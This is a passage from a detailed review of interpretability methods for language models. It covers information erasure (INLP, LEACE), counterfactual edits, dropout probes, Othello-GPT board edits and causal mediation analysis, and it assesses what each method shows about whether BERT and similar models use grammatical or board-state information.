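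Almost any damage to a vector can lower accuracy, so as one control they removed an equal number of random directions. INLP may also remove things that merely correlate with the property, so as a second control they restored the property by attaching a short code for the correct label to each erased vector, retrained the output step, and checked whether accuracy recovered.

| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after random removal | Word accuracy after erasing the property | Word accuracy with labels restored |
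|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 96.1 |
| Phrase start | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
| Phrase end | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 96.9 |

Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT uses grammatical relations, parts of speech and named entities to predict words, but does not use phrase boundaries at this layer. A probe could tell where phrases start and end much better than guessing would, yet erasing that information made BERT very slightly more accurate. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

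The restoration control is a little generous because it retrains the output step and gives it a correct label that BERT never had, which is why the restored scores often exceed 94%. For grammatical relations, even this was not enough to restore performance, which suggests that INLP had destroyed much more than that information. It had removed 738 of 768 directions, and removing 738 random ones did almost as much harm.

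The paper's best-known conclusion is that ease of probing does not predict importance for behaviour. It gives the rank correlation between the two as 8.5, which must be a percentage, since the coefficient cannot exceed 1. Recomputing it from the table gives a magnitude of about 0.09, close to zero. But six properties make a small sample, and the result depends on how probe accuracy is measured. The probe for named entities has the highest raw accuracy mostly because the most common label covers 86% of words. Ranking the properties instead by how far the probe beats always guessing the most common label gives a correlation of 0.77 with the loss in word accuracy. The properties also rank in exactly the same order by this loss as by the number of directions removed, so part of their apparent importance may come from the size of the edit. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by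 importance for this reason. The phrase boundaries are better evidence than the correlation, because they show directly that a model can carry readable information which its next step does not use.

### Grammatical number

Predicting words draws on nearly everything in a vector, so a drop in accuracy is hard to trace to one property. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, chose a task that requires one property, grammatical number. They hid the verb in sentences from Wikipedia and tested whether BERT gave the correct form ("goes") a higher probability than the incorrect one ("go"). They then used INLP to erase number from the vector of the subject noun, or from the vector at the hidden verb's position, at each of BERT's layers.

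Erasing number from the noun lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points at the first layer, 22 at the sixth and 9 at the seventh, and had no effect from the ninth layer on. At the verb's position, erasing number lowered accuracy by at most one point from the first layer to the eighth, 9 points at the ninth, and between 23 and 33 at the last three. Removing random directions from these layers lowered it by at most one point. BERT therefore seems to keep the subject's number in the noun's vector, pass it on over the early and middle layers, and use it at the verb's position near the end.

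Transformers move information between words through attention, so Lasri and colleagues also blocked attention over ranges of layers. Accuracy fell by only about 10 points when they stopped the verb's position from attending to the noun, but by up to 40 when they stopped every word from attending to it. Most of the information about number must therefore reach the verb through other words in the sentence.

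They also erased the verbs' number directions from nouns, and the nouns' number directions from verbs. Neither swap made a difference, so BERT encodes number separately for nouns and verbs. This is a stricter control than removing random directions, because the same procedure found both sets of directions and both carry number. A single probe trained on nouns and verbs together predicted number almost perfectly for both, but erasing the directions it found did little harm at the verb's position, so an accurate probe can be a poor guide to what information the model uses.

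### Smaller edits

Lasri and colleagues had to remove as many as 70 directions from the noun's vector to hide a property with just two labels. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) found a way to hide such a property by removing far less. They proved that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if the average vector is the same for every label.

One half of the proof is short. A linear probe's average output over a set of sentences equals its output on their average vector. If the singular and plural sentences have the same average vector, the probe's average output is therefore the same for both. Under the usual (convex) losses, replacing every output with that average never raises the expected loss, so no linear probe can do better than one that always gives the same output.

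It is therefore enough to make the averages equal. Many edits do this, and LEACE is the one that moves the vectors least, in mean squared distance:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Here μ is the average of all the vectors, W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions in which the labels' averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE removes 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds for the same tags, and a linear classifier could still predict the tags better than by guessing.

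The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. In the earlier toy case, where the subject is singular exactly when a vector's two components have the same sign, the singular and plural vectors both average (0, 0). LEACE would therefore leave every vector unchanged, and a non-linear classifier could still recover the label.

Belrose and colleagues reran the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, erasing the tags from one layer at a time and letting the remaining layers run. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE did little before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. They doubt that the peak at layer 6 reflects part of speech, since INLP had removed hundreds of dimensions. Elazar and colleagues, who subtracted the damage done by random removal, had also found the largest effect at layer 11 when the word was visible, so LEACE, the more careful method, supports that result. Linear probes read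 part of speech best at earlier layers, which supports Elazar and colleagues' other claim that the layer where a property is easiest to read need not be the layer where it matters most.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the final-layer experiment for three of the six properties, using INLP, LEACE and *mean projection*. For each label, mean projection subtracts the average vector of all other inputs from the average vector of the inputs with that label. It then removes the resulting directions in a single step. BERT's word accuracy was 94.1% before erasure. The table gives its accuracy after each erasure, with its accuracy after the removal of equally many random directions in brackets.

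| Method | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues still count the original finding about grammatical relations as reproduced, because accuracy collapsed under every treatment. That seems too generous, since the random control is meant to separate the effect of losing a property from general damage, and here it gave no sign of such an effect. But with mean projection or LEACE, targeted removal did more harm than random removal for all three properties, and restoring the labels brought accuracy to about 97% each time.

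The rerun gives better evidence than the original experiment that BERT uses grammatical relations and parts of speech, but it does not reproduce the original effect sizes. Erasing grammatical relations lowered word-prediction accuracy by 87 points in the original experiment and by 7 with LEACE, less than the 23 points for fine part of speech. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not obtain the data for named entities and phrase boundaries, so they did not retest those conclusions. Their results are at least consistent with the claim that ease of probing is a poor guide to importance. Of the three properties they tested, probes read coarse part of speech most accurately, but erasing it with LEACE did the least harm.

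### Harding's two conditions

The reruns changed only how cleanly the edit isolated the property, and the results moved by as much as 80 points. Harding defines a clean edit. Let a be an edit that turns an activation vector h into a(h), and consider all the successful proxies for a property.

- The *ablate condition*: every proxy g for the target property Z is less certain after the edit, so H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)), where H is entropy.
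- The *control condition*: for every other property Y, each proxy g_Y gives nearly the same prediction as before. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between g_Y(h) and g_Y(a(h)), which measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, is close to zero.

On her account, the system uses the information about Z on a given input if an edit that meets both conditions makes the output worse in an expected way. The control condition guards against false positives. Suppose an experimenter reduces the information about number in "The man with the children ____ at us", and BERT then gives "waves" and "wave" equal probability. If the edit also damaged the vector's information about which words depend on which, BERT may have failed to identify the subject, so the result does not show that it was using the information about number.

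Harding criticises nullspace projection (INLP) on two grounds. First, it only removes information that a linear probe can read, so a non-linear probe can still recover the property afterwards. If the later layers also read the property non-linearly, INLP may not even meet the ablate condition. Second, it erases too much. The ablate condition requires only that the proxies become less certain, but INLP makes them as uncertain as possible and does nothing to protect other properties.

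In the two-dimensional example, several edits meet the ablate condition, but they change the other probe's reading by different amounts. If the first probe turns its reading into a probability with the standard logistic function, a reading of 2 gives 88% for one label, with an entropy of 0.53 bits. INLP takes the reading to 0, which gives 50% and 1 bit. Subtracting w once instead of twice gives (1.4, 0.2), where the first probe's reading is 1, its probability is 73% and its entropy is 0.84 bits. That meets the ablate condition, and the other probe's reading falls only from 2 to 1.4. The vector (2, −1.5) meets both conditions, because it takes the first reading to 0 and leaves the second at exactly 2. It is farther from h than INLP's vector, at a distance of 2.5 rather than 2, so a larger edit can affect the other probe less than a smaller one. LEACE, which minimizes the size of the edit,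 does not guarantee the control condition either. Harding suggests searching for an edit by small steps that make the target probe less certain, with a penalty for any change in the other probes' predictions.

Nobody can train probes for every other property. Harding recommends controlling for the properties that appear in some plausible explanation of the model's behaviour, and comparing any remaining disturbance with that caused by random edits of the same size. An experiment can therefore meet the control condition only to a degree, and how strongly it supports a claim about use depends on how well it meets that condition.

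### What counts as the expected damage

A worse output after an edit is not enough to show that the model was using the targeted property, because an edit can worsen the output without affecting that property. Harding gives an example, which she credits to an anonymous referee, of a model that has to continue "the man with the children" and gives 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". If erasing number leaves it with 50% for each, that is evidence that the model was using number. If the model instead moves to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", its output may be just as bad, but it has lost the tense and still prefers the singular by the same margin.

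Average word accuracy, the main measure in amnesic probing, does not distinguish these cases. For coarse part of speech, Elazar and colleagues also broke down the results by category, this time with the target word hidden. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the" and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT's predictions changed from "and" to "rotate", from "of" to "say" and from "a" to "final". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or a verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after it. A model that had lost part-of-speech information should make this kind of mistake, so these errors are stronger evidence of use than the drop in average accuracy. Lasri and colleagues designed their task to detect the expected damage by comparing two forms of the same verb, so a shift from present to past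 tense would not have counted.

The clause also applies to the choice of inputs. Sentences where grammatical number could not matter are an easy way to test an edit that erases number. If the edit harms the model's performance on such a sentence, Harding takes this as a sign that the edit broke the control condition.

### Using information without needing it

All of these experiments equate using information with being impaired by its removal. But a model could use information and still perform just as well after it is removed from one place, if the model has the same information elsewhere. Similarly, a driver who follows a navigation device along a route she knows by heart is using the device, though she would arrive just as quickly without it.

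BERT seems to contain cases of this kind. By the seventh layer, a linear probe can recover nearly all information about number from the vector at the hidden verb's position. Lasri and colleagues erased it there and BERT's accuracy did not change, presumably because the eighth layer could recover it from the noun and the words around it. Elazar and colleagues observed this kind of recovery directly. When they erased coarse part of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. It is safer to conclude that BERT did not need the information in those vectors than that it did not use it, as a strict reading of the test would imply.

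One remedy is to erase the property at every layer. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to the input of each layer in turn, refitting it each time to the vectors left by the earlier erasures. INLP is too destructive for this, and applying it at several layers makes a model produce gibberish. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, erasing part of speech at every layer raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model relies on part of speech, but it doesn't show which layer's vectors matter. Erasing at every layer may also do other damage. In the open model Pythia 6.9B, it raised the loss from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 one gets by predicting from word frequencies alone, even though a model that had lost only part of speech could still use the rest of the context.

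Interpretability researchers call the wider phenomenon *self-repair*. When they delete one component of a model, such as a neuron, others seem to take over its work. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds these backups by removing the main circuit and then looking for components that mattered little before and matter now. It concludes that a component's causal importance depends on what else remains available. If the same is true of information, we can only say whether a model "uses" a vector's information about number after specifying what else the model may fall back on.

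Self-repair may come from components that respond continuously to a signal's strength, rather than from a reaction to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, had four open models judge whether short statements were true, using pairs of true and false statements that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They gradually moved the signal in these neurons past the point where it favoured neither answer to its value for the opposite answer, and tracked 81 later components. In 68 of them, the contribution to the verdict changed along a nearly straight line. If a component had switched on only when the signal failed, its contribution would have stayed flat and then jumped. Most of the 68 were *counterweights*, whose support for the verdict rose as the main signal fell,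 and many of these had opposed the verdict in the intact model. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, so the net drop understates what the signal contributed. The result comes from one task, and from components chosen because their output weights favour or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect between whole layers. In five of the seven open model families studied, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The average similarity between the two contributions was about −0.2, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (same direction), where unrelated contributions would be near 0. This happens even when nothing has been removed. When the experimenters changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed accordingly.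 Erasing information just after a layer has written it may therefore remove something that the next layer would have partly cancelled anyway. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models do not show this pattern, and the study did not include BERT, so it does not bear directly on the BERT experiments above.

For early layers, Harding suggests measuring the effect of an edit at each later layer rather than only at the final prediction. This is done by passing each layer's vector through the model's output step, and would at least show where the damage disappears.

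### Vectors outside the normal range

An erasure can also do too much harm by producing vectors that later layers never receive in normal use. Suppose a neuron's value is 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones. Setting it to 4 removes the difference. Setting it to 0, a common way of deleting a neuron, pushes it far beyond its value for false statements. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, where 1 is the normal signal and −1 the signal for the opposite answer, zero becomes −4. The smaller the difference between the two normal values, the more extreme zero becomes on this scale, so the strength of the same deletion varies between pairs of statements.

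INLP has this problem too, because it sets the probe's weighted sum to 0 on every input, whatever its usual values are. If singular subjects normally give 5 and plural ones 3, 0 is not neutral. LEACE instead moves the vectors towards their overall average, which is one reason to prefer it. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the average similarity between each vector and its original, on the same scale from −1 to 1. It was 0.31 after INLP erased grammatical relations, 0.37 after INLP erased fine part of speech, and between 0.89 and 0.95 after LEACE. BERT's later steps were not trained on vectors as unusual as INLP's, so their behaviour on such vectors is weak evidence about what they normally do.

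Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that the problem is general. They compared altered with natural vectors for three popular kinds of intervention, not including INLP, and found a shift away from the natural range in each. The shift can be harmless. For example, if the next step multiplies the vector by a matrix M, and M maps the unnatural part v to zero, then M(h + v) = Mh and the shift has no effect downstream. In other cases the unnatural vector activates a pathway that the network does not normally use. They built small networks in which such a pathway produces exactly the output that the experimenter's hypothesis predicts, so the experiment seems to confirm a mechanism that plays no part in normal operation. Whether a shift is harmful depends on the claim being tested, because an edit that leaves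 the output unaffected can still mislead someone studying a layer in between.

They propose a training penalty that keeps altered vectors close to natural ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) argues that this penalty reduces the overall shift without targeting the harmful part, and provides cases with known answers for scoring methods that detect misleading interventions. Amnesic probing also needs such methods, because its random control can detect damage that any edit of the same size would cause, but not a pathway that only the targeted edit activates.

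## Use, tested by editing what a state says

If an experimenter erases grammatical number from BERT's vectors, BERT should give "waves" and "wave" similar probabilities in "The man with the children ____ at us". This is a weak test, because many kinds of damage could have the same effect. A *counterfactual intervention* instead changes the vector so that probes classify the subject as plural. BERT should then give "wave" the higher probability, as it would if the subject really were plural. Damage might happen to cause that switch in one sentence, but it is unlikely to do so in hundreds. Yetman, quoting the philosopher Rosa Cao, makes this a general test: if a state is a representation, changing it should change behaviour in ways that make sense given its supposed content.

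Harding defines the edit with the same proxies she uses for removal. Let q be the label probabilities that the experimenter wants the vector to express, for example 100% plural. An edit a meets the *modify condition* if, for every successful proxy g,

D_KL(q ‖ g(a(h))) < D_KL(q ‖ g(h)),

so that every proxy's prediction moves closer to q. A *modify intervention* must also meet the control condition, which means that it leaves the readings of all other properties nearly unchanged.

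When q puts everything on one label, the divergence is the probe's loss on that label. In the earlier example, with h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), suppose that positive readings mean singular. The reading of 2 gives "plural" a probability of 12% and a loss of 3.07 bits. Projecting out the component along w reduces the reading to 0 and the loss to 1 bit, which meets the modify condition for "plural". The condition requires only movement towards the target, so an experimenter who predicts a change of verb has to move the reading past the point where the probe changes its answer.

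Harding adds that a proposed explanation predicts how an edit should change the model's later internal states, as well as its output. If BERT passes the subject's grammatical number from the noun to the verb's position, editing the number at the noun in an early layer should change the number a probe decodes at the verb in a late layer.

### Following the probe's gradient

To train a probe, one holds the activations fixed and adjusts the probe's weights to lower its loss. Gradient editing holds the weights fixed and adjusts the activations. The experimenter picks a target label, computes how the loss on that label would change with each entry of h, and takes a small step downhill:

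h⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = h⁽ᵏ⁾ − α ∇L(p, g(h⁽ᵏ⁾)).

Here p is the target, L is the cross-entropy loss, the gradient is taken with respect to h, and α sets the step size. In the example, with natural logarithms and α = 1, the reading goes from 2 to 1.12, then 0.37, then −0.22, where the probe favours "plural". With a single linear probe for two labels, every step is along w, so the edited vector stays on the same line as the projected one. With a non-linear probe, the direction can change from step to step.

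Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used this method to edit syntax in BERT. They chose sentences with two readings, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ____ falling." If she saw both, the gap takes "were". If she saw only the boy, and the dog is the subject of a new clause, it takes "was". Using probes that predict either a word's depth in the parse tree or the distance between two words in it, they pushed BERT's vectors towards one parse or the other. Both parses are valid, so the edit does not force the model into an error, unlike the tiny image changes that fool image classifiers.

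When Tucker and colleagues used a three-layer distance probe to edit the vectors of a 24-layer BERT towards the plural parse, plural verbs became significantly more likely for edits at layers 6 to 14 and some others. Edits with the depth probe had no consistent effect, although it also read the vectors accurately. In a second BERT, which had been further trained to answer questions about a text, no probe produced consistent effects, and the layer edited mattered more than the target parse. They suggested that this model had not learned to use the syntax that the probes detected.

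Nothing in the update rule protects other properties. Harding proposes adding a penalty to the loss:

L(p, g(h⁽ᵏ⁾)) + Σ λ_Y L(g_Y(h⁽⁰⁾), g_Y(h⁽ᵏ⁾)),

where the sum runs over the properties Y to be protected, g_Y is a probe for each, h⁽⁰⁾ is the original vector, and λ_Y sets how much each property matters. The penalty has no effect on the first step, because the other probes' predictions have not yet moved. After that it pulls the search away from changes that disturb them. If the second probe in the example reads only the first entry of h, a strong penalty steers the search towards vectors like (2, −4), which the first probe reads as −2 and the second still reads as 2.

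### Flipping a component

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, used a method without any search, which they called AlterRep. It starts with the directions that nullspace projection finds for a property, but reverses the vector's components along them where projection would delete them. In the example, the component of h along w is 2w = (1.2, 1.6), and the rest of h is (0.8, −0.6). Subtracting the component from the rest gives

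(0.8, −0.6) − (1.2, 1.6) = (−0.4, −2.2),

and the probe's reading goes from 2 to −2. The edited vector is the mirror image of the original across the probe's decision boundary. With several directions, AlterRep gives every component the sign that matches the chosen label, so all the classifiers agree. It then multiplies these components by a constant. Harding counts the method as an approximation of the modify intervention for properties with two labels.

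Their experiment concerned relative clauses, which describe a noun, like "that the officers love" in "The skater that the officers love ____ happy." The hidden verb is outside the clause, so it must agree with "skater". If BERT treated it as inside, English grammar would call for a verb that agrees with "officers". Ravfogel and colleagues edited whether BERT represented the hidden verb as inside the clause, and left grammatical number alone. To keep number out of the directions they found, they trained the classifiers only on past-tense sentences, whose verbs look the same in the singular and the plural.

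They used eight directions, multiplied the components by 4, and measured the probability that BERT gave to the wrong choice between "is" and "are". Before any edit, this was 8%. Editing the vector towards "inside" at BERT's middle layers raised it, by up to 14 percentage points at layer 7 of 12. Editing towards "outside" lowered it by at most 2 points, which was within the margin of error. But BERT was nearly always right to begin with, so there was little room for improvement. In the sentences where BERT had preferred the wrong verb, editing towards "outside" lowered that probability by up to 16 points. This may overstate the edit's effect, because almost any disturbance is more likely to help on sentences chosen because BERT got them wrong.

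The controls make the result persuasive. When both nouns had the same number, or the sentence had no relative clause, the edits made no significant difference, as expected from the grammar. Flipping components in ten random sets of eight directions had small effects that followed no pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly, so BERT seems to represent these boundaries in a partly general way. Probes could detect the boundaries accurately at every layer, but edits had the predicted effect only in the middle layers.

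Ravfogel and colleagues explain failed edits cautiously, because the classifiers are linear and BERT's later layers are not. An edit with no effect is therefore weaker evidence than one with the predicted effect. The method also moves vectors a long way. With a multiplier of 4, the two-dimensional example ends at (−4, −7), and its reading changes from 2 to −8. They found similar trends with other multipliers, which suggests that the effect does not depend on moving the vectors this far.

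### When the probe reads a different copy

An edit can also fail because the model stores the same information twice. Suppose a vector consists of two identical copies of a sentence's syntactic structure, and the probe reads the second copy while BERT's later layers read the first. Gradient editing changes only the entries that affect the probe's loss, so it changes the second copy and the output stays the same. The experimenter wrongly concludes that the model does not use syntax.

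In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) tested for such redundancy by splitting BERT's 768-entry vectors in half. They trained a network to estimate how much information each half, and the whole vector, carries about a word's depth in the parse tree. In the ordinary BERT, the estimates were 2.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) for the first half, 2.6 for the second and 2.7 for the whole vector. If the halves' information did not overlap, the whole vector would have carried about 4.8 nats.

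Half a vector is almost always enough to identify the sentence, so this overlap in Shannon information was inevitable. The estimates are still informative because they come from a network of limited power, which could extract most of what it found from either half alone.

Their remedy was the *dropout probe*. At each training step, they set a random share of the vector's entries to zero before passing it to the probe. A probe that relied on one copy would fail whenever that copy was missing, so it learns to use all of them, and the gradient then spreads the edit across them. Harding sees this as a way for a single probe to stand in for the whole set of proxies in her conditions.

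With dropout probes, depth-based edits now worked in the ordinary BERT. The question-answering model, which had given a null result, gave answers that followed the edited parse in all three sets of test sentences, most strongly in sentences such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" Dropout made the probes slightly worse at parsing, so better parsing cannot explain the larger effects. Shorter training explains part of the original failure. Even without dropout, distance probes had a small effect on this model, and the effect was smaller after 30 passes through the training data, as in the 2021 study, than after 100.

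In two other versions of BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, no edit with any probe moved the predictions by more than 1%. One of them had been trained on examples designed to defeat shortcuts, and it scored 99% on sentences of that kind. Tucker and colleagues took the lack of effect as a sign that neither model uses syntax. But both models predicted that the second sentence followed for every one of the ambiguous prompts, so those prompts left little chance to observe a smaller effect. Given the reversal for question answering, this null result is best treated as provisional.

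### A model that learned Othello from lists of moves

In natural language it is hard to say exactly what an edited state should lead to, but in a board game such as Othello it is not. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on who owns the discs all over the board.

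In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. It had eight layers and vectors of 512 entries. Its vocabulary was 60 symbols, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. It received no rules, no board and no information about which squares are adjacent. The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves. On games it had not seen, its top prediction was a legal move 99.99% of the time, compared with less than 7% before training. For a second version, trained on about 112,000 championship games, the figure was about 95%.

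Memorising games could not explain this. Li and colleagues withheld from training every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the game tree, and the model still made legal predictions 99.98% of the time on the full range of games. They noted that different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so the model may have met some of the test positions by another route. Yetman argues that this result rules out a simple look-up table but cannot alone establish a representation. Similarly, a driver who reaches an unfamiliar school may have a map, or may have followed a rule such as "take every right turn".

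Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square of the board was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, little better than linear probes on an untrained network. Non-linear probes were wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained network, so they were not computing the board from traces of the moves.

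They then chose a square, for example one with a white disc, and changed the model's activations at the latest move's position by gradient descent until the probe classified the square as black. They repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth on, because later layers recomputed part of the original board from the unedited activations at earlier moves. If N moves were legal on the edited board, they took the model's N most likely moves and counted the illegal ones among them plus the legal ones missing from them. Merely damaging the model would not lower this count, because they scored its predictions against the legal moves on the edited board, which the game had never produced.

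Half of their 2,000 test cases used positions that no sequence of legal moves can reach, so these positions could not have appeared in the model's training data. The model's predictions followed the rules just as well on them.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, confirmed the main result but corrected Li and colleagues' conclusion that the model encodes the board non-linearly. Linear probes can read the board once the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Nanda and colleagues could therefore edit the encoded board by adding a fixed direction to the activations at each layer, without any search. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square.

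| Edit to one square | Errors without the edit | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search with a non-linear probe, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient search with a non-linear probe, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Adding a direction to change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Adding a direction to remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The simple addition worked as well as the search. Nanda and colleagues also found directions for whether the latest move had flipped a disc. Subtracting that direction for a flipped disc reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the model also uses this information, though this edit worked less well. Some attention heads, the components that move information between positions, attended only to the player's own moves or only to the opponent's, which is consistent with the model tracking discs as "mine" and "yours".

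Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model's own output step often gave the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes first read the whole board correctly. This happened more often as the game went on. They suggest that on a crowded board, where almost every empty square is a legal move, the model can use a shortcut that does not need the whole board. But the board edits still worked in 1,000 late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors. The model probably has at least two ways of finding legal moves late in the game, and a board edit can change the model's output even when a shortcut would have been enough.

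Later work has mostly added evidence from probes. Yetman cites Hazineh and colleagues, who also found the board linearly readable, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) probes several other language models. These studies address the Information criterion. The evidence for Use comes from the edits, and it is strong for this small model and this game.

### What fixes the content

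Editing experiments rest on the philosophical assumption that a state's content is whatever the rest of the system treats it as meaning. Harding makes this assumption explicit. On her account, the downstream layers interpret a vector as a plural subject if every successful proxy for those layers treats it as plural. The experimenter then checks whether the output agrees.

This is close to Millikan's view that the consumer of a representation determines its content. Harding intends her framework to fit producer theories too, but an edited vector has no ordinary producer, since the experimenter made it. If content depends on what the upstream layers have the function of responding to, as Neander holds, an edit can show that the later layers use the state but not what the state is about. Showing what it is about would require evidence of what the upstream layers learned to detect.

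The commitment gives a plausible answer in the Othello case. Which moves are legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, not on their colour. A consumer that only predicts legal moves can therefore use "mine" and "yours" but has no use for "black" and "white". An observer who knows whose turn it is can work out the colours, but on a consumer's view they are not part of what the model represents. The results from probes and edits also suggest that the model represents discs as "mine" and "yours".

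### Uncovering a reading or creating one

An edit that changes the output as predicted might show how the later layers normally use the vector, or it might push them into a response they never give in ordinary operation. The risk of the second depends on how the experimenter finds the edit. Searching directly for activations that make BERT output "wave" would probably succeed whatever BERT represents, so it would show little. The methods above search for a vector that changes the *probe's* answer, without using the model's output. If the output then changes as predicted, the probe and the model are probably responding to the same thing.

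A long enough search could still find a strange vector that happens to satisfy both. The Othello results make this unlikely, because adding one fixed direction, the same for every game, worked as well as a separate search for each. Edits that generalise provide similar evidence. Ravfogel and colleagues' directions worked on types of relative clause not used to find them, and did not affect sentences where the boundary did not matter. We would not expect a response created by the edit itself to follow English grammar in this way.

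The size of an edit also affects what it shows. Yetman describes an experiment in which Templeton and others used a network trained to break the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet into separate features. When they fixed a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its original value, the model brought up the bridge unprompted and even identified itself as the bridge. Yetman thinks such features appear to meet his conditions for representation. The mentions of the bridge support him, but a model that merely reads about the bridge does not claim to be it, so the extreme value explains that claim better than the feature's ordinary content does.

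The same question arises when an edit improves a model. Tucker and colleagues gave the question-answering BERT sentences such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" and edited its vectors towards the correct parse at layer 4. It answered better, and usually better still with more dropout. This shows that the later layers can use a clear parse, but not that they relied on the one in the unedited vector, which may have been too faint to affect the answer. The gains shrank when Tucker and colleagues combined the highest dropout with the most thorough editing, and they suspect that those edits produced vectors unlike any the model normally computes.

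When a real game can reach the edited board, one can compare the edited vector with the vectors that Othello-GPT computes in games that arrive at it. If they are similar, the model's response to the edit probably reflects how it already uses such vectors. Impossible boards do not allow this check, because no real game produces a vector to compare with. They are the most demanding test of whether the model applies the rules square by square, but they also make it hardest to rule out that the edit created the response. Replacing a vector with one that the model computed for another real input avoids invented vectors, but this can only test contents that some real input can produce.

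## Matching a network to an algorithm

An experimenter who wants a realistic replacement vector can take one from the model itself. For example, they can run BERT on "The men with the children ____ at us" and store the vector it computes at some layer and position. They then run BERT on "The man with the children ____ at us", put the stored vector in the same place, and run the remaining layers. If BERT now prefers "wave" to "waves", the stored vector caused the change. Researchers call this an *interchange intervention*, or activation patching. The *source* is the input that supplies the stored vector, and the *base* is the input the model is processing when the vector is inserted.

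### Causal mediation analysis

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used such swaps to find the parts of GPT-2 that carry gender stereotypes. They borrowed the method from the statistics of cause and effect. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the *mediator*. In a language model, the treatment is a change to the input and the mediator is a neuron or an attention head.

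In their worked example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The *total effect* is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The *direct effect* is the same measure when the word changes to "man" but the mediator keeps its value for "nurse". The *indirect effect* is the measure when the word stays "nurse" but the mediator takes the value it would have for "man", which is an interchange intervention on a single component.

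On a set of pronoun puzzles, swapping 10 of the 144 attention heads in a small GPT-2 had as much effect as swapping all of them. For sentences about professions, the neurons with the largest indirect effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer. This is weak evidence of where the model handles gender, because swapping a word's embedding is close to swapping the word. "Nurse" and "man" also differ in more than gender, so a neuron that responds to medical words could have an indirect effect.

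### What a swap takes for granted

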